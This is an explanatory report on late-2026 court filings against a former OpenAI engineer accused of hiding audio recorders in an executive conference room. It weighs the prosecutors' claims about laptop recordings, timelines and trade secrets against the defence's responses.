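# The November 2026 court filings on secretly recorded OpenAI meetings

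## Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan, and how did the case begin?

In late November 2026, federal prosecutors told a court in San Francisco that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, had more than 160 hours of recordings on his laptop. They said at least one recording captured a meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. They also alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox, photographed confidential documents and had ties to the Saudi government, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*.

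Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and none of these claims has been tested at trial. The case against him began about two months earlier, when OpenAI staff found a small recorder behind a television.

### Career

Alfozan is a 35-year-old Saudi national who grew up in the kingdom's Eastern Province. His father taught at a technical college in Dammam and introduced him to computer science teachers and students, according to *OpenAI窃听案主角阿尔福赞* (2026), the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's summary of *Business Insider* reporting. He has called his entry into Mawhiba, a Saudi programme for gifted pupils, a turning point. In 2011 he went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and he also attended the University of California, Berkeley. He has been a lawful permanent resident of the United States since September 2020, and his lawyers say he had a US citizenship interview coming up in November 2026.

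*Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* (Kanchwala, 2026) lists Alfozan as a senior systems engineer at Meta, the owner of Facebook, and a founding engineer at Nash, a company that builds AI tools for logistics. Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026), quoting the *New York Times*, says he left Meta for a start-up that had been through the Silicon Valley accelerator Y Combinator, presumably Nash. News reports often omit the start-up and give his career as Meta followed by OpenAI, as Combs (2026) does in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*. His LinkedIn profile also mentions SAP and Microsoft.

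The Saudi venture capital firm RAED Ventures announced Alfozan as one of its roughly 20 venture partners on 8 February 2025, according to 凤凰网's *涉嫌在OpenAI会议室安装录音设备的工程师阿尔福赞身份揭晓* (2026), which relays a *Fortune* article. His photograph was still on the firm's website after his arrest. RAED did not tell *Fortune* whether the relationship was still active, and OpenAI did not say whether it had allowed him to hold an outside investment role while he worked there.

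OpenAI and the prosecutors agree that Alfozan started at the company in July 2025. His LinkedIn profile gives September, and OpenAI did not explain the gap. Descriptions of his job also differ slightly. Prosecutors call him an engineer, the *San Francisco Chronicle*, citing them, put him on the product team, and his LinkedIn title was "engineering lead". None of these descriptions makes him an executive, which matters because he had no part in the meetings at issue.

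Very little information is available about his pay. In ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, prosecutors refer to "significant compensation from a decade of high-tech employment" and to at least two bank accounts in Saudi Arabia. The story does not give his salary or number of shares. He had OpenAI stock that had not yet vested, meaning that he would own it only if he stayed long enough. Prosecutors say he told a contact on WhatsApp that he would not leave the company until it had vested. He therefore had a financial reason to stay at OpenAI, whatever else he was doing there, and something to lose if he was caught.

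Alfozan was open about wanting to take what he learned back to Saudi Arabia. He founded a non-profit that connects Silicon Valley talent with Saudi companies. In an interview published in September 2026, the month prosecutors say he hid the recorder, he said that Silicon Valley was the best place to build technical expertise and that people could then take those skills home. Even after his arrest, the remark is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because taking skills home is lawful and many engineers who work abroad would say the same.

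### The two recorders

The first recorder was found in an executive conference room in one of OpenAI's San Francisco buildings. Gioino (2026) gives the fullest account of the find in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, drawing on an FBI agent's sworn affidavit. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room. OpenAI's leaders met there, and the company also used it to brief government officials and business partners. Conversations there often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release announcing the case, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or join its meetings.

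OpenAI staff found the television device on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of the set. The company concluded that someone had installed it on or about 28 September. That date is an inference, because OpenAI had no camera inside the room at the time, but two details in the affidavit fit it. The device's firmware, the software built into it, dates from 28 September, and office cameras put Alfozan near the room that day from 2:18 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. The cameras placed him near it on ten different days that month, which alone would prove little because he worked there, but the four hours on 28 September are harder to explain.

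Gioino identifies the recorder as a Seeed XIAO ESP32-S3 Sense, a circuit board about the size of a thumb, with a microphone and memory card storage, from a manufacturer in Shenzhen. It could also connect to a camera, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested after hiding recording device in conference room*. The board gets power through a USB port, so a recorder in the back of a television can run without a battery.

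*OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the discovery of a "sophisticated recording device" and said it had used its own AI models to identify it. That description is compatible with the board being a part that hobbyists buy, because the features OpenAI pointed to (encryption, audio monitoring and a design meant to escape detection) would come mostly from the software somebody loaded onto it and from the hiding place.

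It is unknown whether the television device ever recorded a conversation. OpenAI made a forensic copy of the memory card, and the FBI agent wrote that "none of the files on it could be recovered or decrypted". OpenAI and the Justice Department have both described the contents as encrypted, but the agent, writing under oath, said only that they "may have been". The files might instead be unreadable because they are damaged.

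After the discovery, OpenAI worked with the FBI, and by 5 October there was a camera in the room. At 1:20 that afternoon, it filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. *Fortune* captioned the image as showing him trying to retrieve the recorder. That is a reasonable guess, but prosecutors allege only that he entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. The footage cannot show him planting the television device, because OpenAI had found it five days earlier.

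OpenAI's security staff found the second recorder the same day, when they searched a bag Alfozan had left in a printer room. The bag held his wallet, his ID and another Seeed board, which they removed. He told the company he had lost the bag, and he collected it from lost property around noon on 6 October. He then wrote to say that items had been stolen from it. The list that Gioino quotes includes a credit card, about $500 in cash, headphones and a power bank, but no recorder.

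Of the physical evidence made public in October, the bag ties Alfozan most directly to the television device. It held his identification and a board of the same make, whereas the camera footage needs some interpretation. The bag's contents don't prove who put the other board behind the television, so prosecutors also rely on questions about meeting rooms that he allegedly asked a work assistant, and on instructions for building a recorder that someone requested from a chatbot through an account in his wife's name. They have not charged his wife.

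### Arrest and announcement

FBI agents arrested Alfozan on Friday 9 October, three days before a flight he had booked to Saudi Arabia. OpenAI dismissed him, reportedly the same day, and said it had coordinated the timing with federal investigators to avoid interfering with their work. The public learned of the case on Tuesday 13 October, when the court unsealed the complaint and Alfozan first appeared before a judge.

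Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and asked people to withhold judgment. He said that Alfozan was "proud" to work at OpenAI and that the arrest came as a "surprise" to him (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). Alfozan had not entered a plea at the time.

The main dates up to the end of October are these.

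| Date in 2026 | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 17 August to 16 September | Alfozan asks an internal OpenAI assistant about meeting rooms | Prosecutors |
| About 28 September | Someone installs the television device | OpenAI |
| 30 September | OpenAI staff find it | OpenAI |
| 5 October | A camera films Alfozan looking behind the television; security staff find a second recorder in his bag | FBI affidavit |
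| 6 October | He collects the bag and reports thefts from it | FBI affidavit |
| 9 October | The FBI arrests him | Justice Department |
| 10 October | His wife and infant son leave the United States | Prosecutors |
| 13 October | He appears in court for the first time; the court unseals the complaint | Justice Department |
| 16 October | His lawyers ask for his release, with 46 letters of support | Defence filing |
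| 18 October | Prosecutors file a memo asking the court to detain him until trial | Prosecutors |
| 19 October | After a hearing, the court orders him to stay in custody | Court |

### The charge and the court papers

The October complaint contains one count, the interception charge, under 18 U.S.C. § 2511(1)(b). This section of the federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to use a device to intercept oral communications, or to try to. Because an attempt is enough, prosecutors do not have to show that the television device captured any speech. That helps their case, since nobody has managed to read the device's memory card. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a $250,000 fine and three years of supervised release, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

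The government charged Alfozan with bugging a room, which is also a narrower accusation than officials' language implied when they announced it. Craig Missakian, the chief federal prosecutor for the district, spoke of people "who seek to steal our technology", and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of "foreign threats". Their statements alone could have suggested that the charge was espionage. The complaint does not accuse Alfozan of stealing trade secrets, a point *Fortune* stressed at the time, and Bot Mutiny noted that the press release alleged no involvement by any government.

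Many federal cases begin with a criminal complaint. An investigator, usually a federal agent, names the offence, sets out the facts in an attached affidavit and swears to them before a magistrate judge. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), from an unrelated smuggling case in Texas, uses the standard form, in which the agent declares the contents "true to the best of my knowledge and belief". The judge then decides, without hearing from the defence, whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is a much higher standard.

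Agents also choose what to include in a complaint. In another smuggling case, an agent of the U.S. Department of Homeland Security (2024) wrote that the affidavit was "intended to show merely that there is sufficient probable cause" and did not contain everything the agent knew. Such wording is routine, so when a complaint omits something, investigators may have had no evidence of it or may have seen no need to mention it yet. The October complaint, for example, mentions no foreign government, but within a week prosecutors were writing about Saudi officials in other papers.

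Alfozan's detention hearing went to Magistrate Judge Alex G. Tse. A magistrate judge is a federal judge who handles the early stages of a case, including approving complaints and arrest warrants, telling defendants what the charges are, and deciding whether they go home or stay in jail before trial. A district judge, not a magistrate judge, presides over trials for serious crimes and can overturn a magistrate judge's decision on release. A complaint alone cannot bring a felony case to trial. Unless the defendant gives up the right to an indictment, the government must get one from a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear the prosecution's evidence in private.

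Most of what the public has learned about Alfozan since 13 October comes from memos and motions in which lawyers for each side try to persuade a judge. A prosecutor who writes that a laptop contains certain recordings is making a claim about evidence that the defence may not have examined and no witness has yet explained in court. The usual rules of evidence do not apply in disputes over pretrial release, and lawyers may summarise what they expect to prove. A judge ruling on release considers how strong the evidence looks, but only to decide whether the defendant will return to court and whether anyone would be in danger in the meantime.

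Prosecutors wrote the November filings for the dispute over whether Alfozan should be free before trial. Late that month, Combs (2026) reported in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* that he was out on bond, a promise of money that is forfeited if a defendant fails to appear in court.

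## What did prosecutors say they found on the laptop?

On Monday 23 November 2026, the day before a hearing on Alfozan's release, prosecutors filed a paper opposing it. They said investigators had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings. They also alleged that he had photographed a confidential document about a deal with another company. Until then, the public case had included no recorded speech, because the FBI could not read the television device's memory card.

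The *New York Times* and Bloomberg reported on the filing the same day, and other outlets relayed their accounts. The most detailed list of what prosecutors say they found comes from the Indian news site Jagran (2026), which summarised the *Times* report in Hindi. Techkoll's *Åklagare* (2026), a Swedish article written by an AI system and reviewed by a human editor, distinguishes the *Times*'s reporting from Bloomberg's. Both articles are second-hand, so small differences between them may come from translation.

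### The audio files

Prosecutors said the audio files were in folders arranged by date, according to Jagran. There were 15 folders, covering 8 to 28 September, and on 12 days the recordings included meetings in the executive conference room. The computer was Alfozan's own, which matters because an engineer would likely have far fewer ordinary reasons to keep recordings of meetings on a private computer than on a company one.

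The dates suggest that somebody recorded on every working day for three weeks. There are 15 weekdays from Tuesday 8 September 2026, the day after Labor Day, to Monday 28 September, which matches the number of folders if each covers one day. The match could be a coincidence. If each folder does cover one day, most of them are older than the television device, which was presumably installed on about 28 September, so something else probably made those recordings.

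Prosecutors counted hundreds of audio files on the computer and dozens of recorded OpenAI meetings or conversations. News reports variously say "hundreds" or "dozens", and *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (Borja, 2026) uses both. Many recorders split long audio into shorter files, so several files could hold a single conversation, and others could contain no conversation at all.

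The length of the audio is less certain than the number of folders. The figure of more than 160 hours appears to come from the *Financial Times* report *OpenAI engineer possessed dozens of meeting recordings, say US prosecutors*. Neither Jagran nor Techkoll gives a total length. It is unclear whether the 160 hours covers every audio file on the laptop or only the OpenAI meetings.

The 160-hour total probably includes long stretches of silence, audio from several places, or files unrelated to OpenAI. It averages nearly 11 hours for each of the 15 folders. If all of it came from the executive conference room on 12 days, the average would be more than 13 hours a day, which is longer than most meeting rooms are in use. The 60 meetings would have to average two hours and 40 minutes each to fill 160 hours. It is therefore safer to read the total as the combined length of the audio files than as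 160 hours of OpenAI's leaders talking.

### What the meetings were about

The recorded meetings concerned customers, AI safety (work on preventing AI systems from causing harm) and a briefing for a foreign government, according to Techkoll's summary of the *Times*. Jagran lists the participants as OpenAI employees, customers and representatives of a foreign government. Neither outlet quotes the recordings or names any of the speakers. The descriptions are also broad, since a meeting about AI safety could be anything from a discussion of unpublished test results to a conversation about hiring.

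Some of the conversations were with lawyers. OpenAI told investigators that these were covered by attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps a client's confidential requests for legal advice and the lawyer's answers out of court. To make that claim, OpenAI presumably had to hear some of the audio, read a transcript or at least learn who was in the room. Prosecutors often have a separate team screen privileged material so that the lawyers running the case never see it. If they did so here, the November filings may describe recordings that those lawyers had not heard in full.

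### The meeting with a foreign government

Prosecutors said that at least one recording captured a meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. They did not identify the government, according to Jagran. The reports also leave out the date, the names and ranks of the officials, and what either side said.

The briefing in Techkoll's list of subjects is probably the same event. The FBI agent had sworn in October that OpenAI used the executive conference room to brief government officials, so a recorder there could have picked up such a meeting. Whoever made the recording may have wanted that meeting specifically, or may have recorded everything in the room. Folders for every working day would fit the second explanation better.

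None of the reports supports or rules out the possibility that the visitors were Saudi, though prosecutors also wrote about Alfozan's contacts with Saudi officials. The missing name doesn't show that the meeting was especially sensitive, because federal prosecutors routinely avoid naming outsiders in court papers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device in San Francisco* (2026) notes that they even called OpenAI "Company 1" in the October complaint.

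### Was he at the meetings?

Prosecutors wrote that Alfozan "recorded many meetings that he had no authority to, and did not, attend", without notifying anyone at OpenAI or getting permission from anyone there (quoted in Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026).

In October prosecutors had said only that Alfozan had no right to enter the executive conference room or join its meetings. They have now added that he was absent from many of the recorded meetings. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows a person to record a conversation if he takes part in it or a participant has agreed to the recording, unless he does so to commit a crime or another legal wrong. Prosecutors say neither condition was met for those meetings. If they can prove this, Alfozan could not defend those recordings as notes of his own meetings.

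Prosecutors qualified this claim, writing that the evidence "strongly suggests" it and referring to "many" meetings, not all. Some of the files may therefore come from meetings he was entitled to attend. Recording those might break company rules, or California law, which generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to be recorded, but it would not ordinarily be the federal crime in the interception charge.

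Prosecutors have not publicly explained how they know who was present. Calendar invitations, office cameras and the other participants could help establish this, as could the audio if his voice is missing from a small meeting where everyone else speaks. Prosecutors have an easier task with the 12 days of recordings from the executive conference room, since they say he had no legitimate reason to be there.

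### Did the recordings contain trade secrets?

Prosecutors said that many of the recorded meetings contained possible trade secrets and that Alfozan had probably captured some, according to Techkoll's summary of Bloomberg. Focal News also writes that many of the discussions "may contain trade secrets".

"Possible" and "probably" are compatible, because prosecutors can be unsure whether any particular meeting included a trade secret and still think it likely that at least one of dozens of meetings among a company's leaders did. That broader claim is easier to support than a claim about a specific recording, but it is less useful at a trial, where prosecutors bringing a trade-secret charge would have to identify specific information.

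The caution is reasonable, because confidential information is not always a trade secret. A trade secret must have economic value because it is not generally known, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. A plan to release a product next week may be confidential today but worthless to a rival by the end of the month. An unpublished training method is much more likely to qualify. To tell them apart, prosecutors would need to have the recordings reviewed with people who know OpenAI's work, and they were writing about six weeks after the arrest.

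Prosecutors said they found dozens of recordings, many of which might include trade secrets. Some coverage states this more strongly. Borja's full headline refers to "dozens of recordings of discussions of 'trade secrets'", with only the inner quotation marks to signal doubt.

### Transcripts and Codex

Investigators also found AI-generated transcripts of some of the recordings, which Alfozan had sorted by date and content, according to Focal News. Jagran and Techkoll do not mention transcripts.

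If the claim is right, the transcripts make the collection much more useful. It is hard to search 160 hours of audio, but anyone can search text for a customer's name or a project in seconds and send a page of it to someone else. Sorting by content also suggests that he meant to come back to the material. It does not prove that he read it, because transcription software can label conversations by topic automatically. The name of the tool that produced the transcripts is not public.

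Focal News's paraphrases warrant some caution because another of its statements is wrong. It reports that the 5 October camera footage showed Alfozan planting the device, but OpenAI had already found the device by then. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) contains the same mistake. Focal News's direct quotations from prosecutors are more reliable than its summary of the evidence.

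Separately, prosecutors said that Alfozan used Codex, OpenAI's AI tool for writing software, through his wife's account to build the recorder and add voice recognition to it, according to Jagran. Jagran does not report that he used Codex to transcribe, sort or otherwise manage the files.

"Voice recognition" is vague, and the Hindi phrase is no more exact. It could mean software that turns speech into text, identifies who is speaking, or starts recording when it hears a voice. If the software recorded only when people spoke, the 160 hours would be mostly conversation, with little silence. If it converted speech to text, that might explain the transcripts.

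The Codex claim resembles the October allegation about chatbot requests from Alfozan's wife's account. Gioino's headline attributes those requests to Alfozan. Prosecutors may be describing the same requests with the product's name added, or they may have found more. Either way, they still have to show who was typing, since the account was not in his name.

### The photographed document

Prosecutors said that on 5 October Alfozan photographed every page of a confidential document about a strategic partnership between OpenAI and another company. Jagran gives the date and the detail about every page. Techkoll, also citing the *Times*, calls the document a term sheet, a summary of a proposed deal's main terms that is usually written before the binding contract. Neither report names the other company. Moon mentions uploads to the storage service Dropbox and photographs of "confidential files",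 so there may have been more than one document.

He allegedly took the photographs on the same day as the camera footage and the search of his bag, though it is unclear whether he took them before or after those events. They are a week later than the last dated folder of audio, so by the prosecutors' account he was still collecting information after OpenAI had found the television device.

The interception charge concerns spoken conversations, so photographing a document cannot be part of that offence. The photographs could still help prosecutors argue that he wanted OpenAI's business information and did not record meetings by accident or out of curiosity. Taking a term sheet from somebody else's desk and photographing it would be more serious than photographing one received for work, though that may still break company rules. The reports do not explain how he got the document, or whether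 investigators found the photographs on the laptop, on a phone or in an online account.

### Which filing contains which claim?

Prosecutors made the two main filings in November. On 23 November they opposed Alfozan's request for release, and on 25 November they asked the court to revoke the release that the magistrate judge had granted the day before. The date of a press report can help show which filing a claim came from, because anything published on 23 or 24 November cannot have come from the second.

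| Claim | Reported by | Filing |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of audio files, 15 dated folders, 12 days in the executive room | Jagran, from the *New York Times* | Opposition to release, 23 November |
| More than 160 hours of audio | Apparently the *Financial Times* | Probably the opposition |
| Dozens of meetings, many with possible trade secrets | Techkoll, from Bloomberg | Opposition |
| At least one meeting with a foreign government | Jagran and Techkoll, from the *New York Times* | Opposition |
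| Conversations that OpenAI calls privileged | Jagran | Opposition |
| Photographs of a partnership document | Jagran and Techkoll | Opposition |
| Use of Codex to build the recorder | Jagran | Opposition or an earlier paper |
| AI-generated transcripts | Focal News | Either |
| Many meetings he did not attend | Focal News | Either |

Focal News's 3 December article discusses the second motion but does not attribute the transcripts or the sentence about attendance to a particular filing. The passages KQED quotes from the second motion concern Alfozan's reasons to leave the country, not the contents of his laptop. Prosecutors may have repeated the earlier inventory in that motion, since they were asking the court to reconsider the same defendant and the same risk. If they did, the second filing adds no independent support for the claims in the first.

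### What has the defence said?

Alfozan's lawyers have not publicly explained the files. In a motion for his release, filed in the week before the prosecutors' inventory became public, his attorney David Rizk wrote that prosecutors had admitted they had "found no new evidence to support the theory" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets, and none to support "speculation" that he was an unregistered Saudi agent. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes the motion from a CNBC report.

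Jagran reports a broader admission, that prosecutors had found no evidence of spying, trade-secret theft or work as a foreign agent. The quoted wording, "no new evidence", is the better guide, and it is narrower because it doesn't cover any evidence prosecutors already had in October. That wording is also the defence's description of what prosecutors conceded.

Prosecutors replied that Rizk's motion "appears to presume, without support, that the government's investigation is complete". They said they were still looking into whether Alfozan had shared the recordings with anyone. It is unclear whether investigators found the recordings after making the admission or already had them and did not regard them as proof of theft. They could have taken that view because a recording of a secret does not by itself show what its maker planned to do with it.

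The defence had little time to respond, because prosecutors filed their inventory on a Monday and the hearing was the next day. Afterwards, Rizk said only that he was grateful for the decision and looked forward to "defending the case". Defence lawyers seldom explain evidence before they have examined it themselves, since a hasty account can hurt their client later, so their silence is a poor guide to whether Alfozan has an explanation. He could dispute that he made the recordings, that he was the person using his wife's account, or that he had no right to record the meetings.

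## Did the recordings come from the device behind the television?

Most of the recordings almost certainly did not. OpenAI believes someone installed the device behind the television on about 28 September 2026, and staff found it on 30 September. Prosecutors say the recordings on Alfozan's laptop began almost three weeks before that installation date, so something else probably made nearly all of them.

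Some coverage nevertheless attributes the recordings to the television device. Pearl (2026), in *The Guy Accused of Bugging OpenAI Allegedly Captured Possible Trade Secrets*, writes that the recorder "allegedly worked beautifully" and, citing the *New York Times*, that prosecutors claim it recorded conversations with customers and privileged legal discussions. Borja also traces the recordings to a covert device in a conference room. The sentence from the filing that Pearl quotes through Bloomberg places the conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026" and the files on Alfozan's computer, but it does not name a recorder. Prosecutors may have attributed some recordings to the television device elsewhere in the filing, or Pearl may have read that into the *Times* report.

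Pearl also says the device behind the television filmed Alfozan when he looked there. That is probably a mix-up with the room's camera, which Gioino says took the picture.

### Dates and hours

The 15 folders on the laptop were dated from 8 to 28 September. The television device overlaps with only the last of those dates, so it could have filled at most one folder.

The length of the audio also suggests that the device behind the television did not make all the recordings. A single recorder could make at most 72 hours of audio in three full days, but the laptop reportedly held more than 160. The limit is even lower if Alfozan installed the device, because office cameras first showed him near the room at 2:18 p.m. on 28 September.

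| Period of non-stop recording | Maximum length | Share of 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| All of 28, 29 and 30 September | 72 hours | 45% |
| 2:18 p.m. on 28 September to midnight on 30 September | 57 hours 42 minutes | 36% |
| 2:18 p.m. to midnight on 28 September, the date of the last folder | 9 hours 42 minutes | 6% |

OpenAI inferred the installation date, so it could be wrong by a few days. But to record 160 hours of audio by the end of 30 September, the device would have had to run continuously from the morning of 24 September, four days before the date of its firmware.

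The calculation in hours assumes that all 160 hours are September recordings of OpenAI meetings, but the total may include unrelated audio or duplicate files. If the OpenAI recordings came to less than 72 hours, their length would no longer rule out the device behind the television.

The folder dates would still count against the device being the source. They could be wrong, since people can type any date into a folder's name and small circuit boards often lose track of the date without power. But such an error would have to spread two or three days of audio across 15 dates, and investigators can check those dates against OpenAI's calendars.

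September 2026 had 21 working days, excluding Labor Day. Spread evenly over those days, 160 hours is about 7.6 hours a day, roughly what a recorder would collect if left running through office hours. Spread over the 15 folders, it averages nearly 11 hours each, which would require a recorder that ran into the evening or two recorders running at once.

### The alleged preparation

Prosecutors say that between 17 August and 16 September, Alfozan asked an AI assistant that OpenAI provides to its staff about building addresses and about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. According to Gioino, he wanted to know which rooms held six or more people and which hosted important meetings. He also allegedly typed, "How about external partners, where would those usually meet with".

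Many employees have to find a room for six people, and an engineer expecting visitors might ask where partners usually meet. But Alfozan had worked at OpenAI for more than a year by then, so he was not still learning his way around. He also allegedly began asking three weeks before the date of the first folder of recordings and was still asking eight days after it. If both sets of dates are right, he may have been looking for more rooms to record, or for the times of particular meetings.

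Gioino writes that he chose the executive conference room because people discussed highly confidential matters there. The U.S. Department of Justice press release describes the room in much the same words but does not attribute that motive to him. The room's purpose makes the motive plausible, though prosecutors would need evidence of what he knew about it.

The requests about building a recorder came later, from 24 to 30 September, through a chatbot account linked to his wife. They covered continuous recording, listening live and encrypting the stored files. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes another request, about decrypting recordings from a memory card after it had been removed. The user also asked for help with a second recorder and then a third.

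Investigators connect the account to Alfozan partly because it referred to his own chatbot account and shared unique identifiers and internet addresses with it. The shared addresses are weak evidence, since a couple living together normally use the same internet connection. The identifiers could be much stronger evidence if they belong to a device that only he used, but Gioino does not explain what kind they were.

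His lawyers have called him an "overly curious tinkerer without any more nefarious intentions", according to a *Financial Times* report quoted by Pearl. Curiosity would explain the requests about the recorder, because building one is legal and engineers build such devices for fun. But it is a poor explanation for dozens of recordings of colleagues' meetings, if prosecutors can show that he made them.

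### What else could have made the recordings?

The most likely source is a recorder that someone hid in the executive conference room earlier in September. Prosecutors say the laptop held recordings of meetings there on 12 days, and office cameras showed Alfozan near the room on ten days that month. The numbers could differ because a recorder left overnight would not need a visit every day. OpenAI had no camera inside the room in September, so there is no footage to show whether anyone hid a recorder there.

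It could even have been the same circuit board. The firmware date shows when somebody prepared the software OpenAI found on the board, but someone could have used the board earlier with older software. The published evidence does not show when Alfozan or anyone else bought the board.

The chatbot requests came too late to explain most of the recordings. If there is one folder for each weekday from 8 to 28 September, 12 of the 15 folders predate the first request, on 24 September, and so do at least nine of the 12 days of recordings from the executive room. Whoever made those recordings already had a working device, perhaps a recorder from a shop, and may have turned to the chatbot for a better one. Alternatively, the FBI agent may have cited only some of the requests.

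The board from Alfozan's bag is the only other recorder that investigators are publicly known to have. It could have recorded in the executive room or elsewhere, but neither Gioino nor Bot Mutiny says whether it held any audio or when someone loaded its software. If someone built it in response to the chatbot requests, it is too new to have made most of the recordings. The third recorder may never have existed, since a request for help does not prove that anyone finished it.

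A phone or the laptop would have been simpler. Either could have recorded a meeting that Alfozan attended, and prosecutors say only that he missed "many" of the meetings, so this may account for some of the files. It is a less convincing explanation for the recordings from the executive room, where he would have had to leave his own phone or computer behind on 12 days without anybody noticing. On the other three days, the recordings apparently included no meetings from that room, so any OpenAI meetings recorded then took place elsewhere, where he may have been allowed to be.

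The audio could have reached the laptop by live transmission. The request for live listening suggests that whoever made it wanted to hear the room from a distance, and a recorder that sends sound over a wireless network can also send it to a computer to be saved. That would explain how the laptop could contain audio from 28 September even though OpenAI ended up with the memory card. It would not explain the earlier folders unless a similar device was already in the room. OpenAI's network records might show such a connection, but neither the company nor prosecutors have publicly described one.

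Encryption would not have stopped the person who set it up from using the recordings. Someone with the key could take out the card, copy the files to a laptop and put the card back. The request about decrypting a removed card and Alfozan's alleged look behind the television on 5 October both fit that method. But nobody could have collected this card by hand after OpenAI took it.

Investigators may be able to settle much of this by making test recordings with the two boards and comparing them with the files on the laptop, since file formats, settings and background noise often differ between devices. A match with the device behind the television would be especially useful to prosecutors, who have so far been unable to show publicly that it recorded anything.

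Prosecutors do not need to match the laptop files to the device behind the television to prove the interception charge, since trying to record is enough. If the files came from other devices, prosecutors could still use them to argue that Alfozan put the recorder there on purpose, and might consider further charges for the earlier recordings. The defence could reply that files from an unknown recorder do not show who hid the one behind the television.

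### Dropbox and onward sharing

According to Moon, prosecutors allege that Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox. Moon's summary does not identify the files, which may have included meeting recordings, transcripts, the photographs of confidential documents or something else. The date of the uploads would also matter, because files uploaded in September might be routine copies of the collection, while a sudden upload after 5 October, when he knew that someone had taken things from his bag, would look more like an attempt to save it.

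Files on Dropbox stay private unless their owner shares them, and people use the service for backups and to move files between their own devices. Even a private upload could breach OpenAI's rules and put confidential material outside the company's control. To show that another person received a file, prosecutors would need further evidence, such as an invitation to a shared folder, a link in a message or a download from somebody else's account. Dropbox may have records of these, and US investigators can seek them with a court order.

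Prosecutors have not publicly alleged that anyone received the recordings. They said in November that they were still investigating whether the defendant had shared them, and KQED's account of their 25 November motion mentions his communications with Saudi officials but no transfer of recordings. Prosecutors were trying to persuade a judge to keep him in jail, so they would have had a strong reason to present any proof of a transfer then. The judge, Alex G. Tse, told them on 24 November that "there is no spy story that we're talking about right now", according to The Jerusalem Post.

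That makes it less likely that they had found a transfer by late November, but does not rule one out. Prosecutors sometimes hold back evidence to protect an investigation, and six weeks is a short time to search phones, online accounts and hundreds of audio files. Alfozan could also have shared recordings in ways that leave little trace, such as playing one to somebody or copying it to a memory stick, and anyone with access to a live feed could have listened without receiving a file.

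He may have sent the files to other companies' computers without meaning to share them. Many transcription services process audio on their own servers, so if he used one to make the AI-generated transcripts, it would have received the recordings. The use of his wife's chatbot account is not evidence that she had access to the files on his laptop.

He could also have planned to carry the files out of the country on his laptop. His flight to Saudi Arabia was scheduled for 12 October, and he would not have needed Dropbox if he took the laptop with him. But most people travel with their laptops, so the booking is weak evidence of what he meant to do with the recordings.

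## What could the recordings reveal, and how did OpenAI and the government respond?

A listener could learn about OpenAI's plans, prices and research from the recordings, but could not get a working copy of its AI models. The public does not know what people said in the meetings, so the possible damage is hard to estimate. As of early December 2026, neither prosecutors nor OpenAI appeared to have reported any damage.

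### What could a listener learn?

Executives at a meeting would probably discuss research results more than research methods. To decide whether to release a model, they need to know how well it performs, what it costs to run and what is wrong with it, but they rarely need the settings engineers used to train it. Results can still help a rival choose methods that worked on a large model and avoid spending money on ones that failed. Companies seldom publish their failures, so a rival would have few other ways to learn about them.

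A sound recording also misses anything shown on a screen. The executive conference room had a television, presumably used for slides, and a remark about a chart may mean little to someone who cannot see it. Prosecutors have not publicly alleged that anyone recorded video.

OpenAI's computing plans would probably stay useful for longer than its release dates, because AI companies arrange chips, electricity and data centres years ahead. A competitor who knew how much computing power OpenAI expected to have in 2028 could estimate how large a model OpenAI could train, and a supplier who knew how badly OpenAI needed chips could charge more.

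A rival who knows a customer's terms can undercut the price, and other customers can demand the same discount. The deal document that Alfozan allegedly photographed might be worth more than a recording of the same negotiations, because it would contain the exact terms. If the other company is publicly traded, news of an unannounced deal could also be valuable to traders.

Safety findings could affect people with no connection to OpenAI. If a meeting dealt with a way to make a model give dangerous instructions, anyone who heard about it could try it before engineers fixed the problem. OpenAI's talks with its lawyers would mostly interest its opponents in court.

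Visiting foreign officials might explain what they wanted to buy, what they would pay or where they wanted their data stored. A third government could use this information in its own negotiations with either side. But if the recorded meeting was a briefing, as Techkoll reports, OpenAI's staff may have done most of the talking. In that case the recording would show more about what OpenAI tells governments in private than about what the visitors thought.

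### Why is this different from stealing a model?

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable hardware and software can run the model without paying to train it, and can retrain it to remove its safety restrictions.

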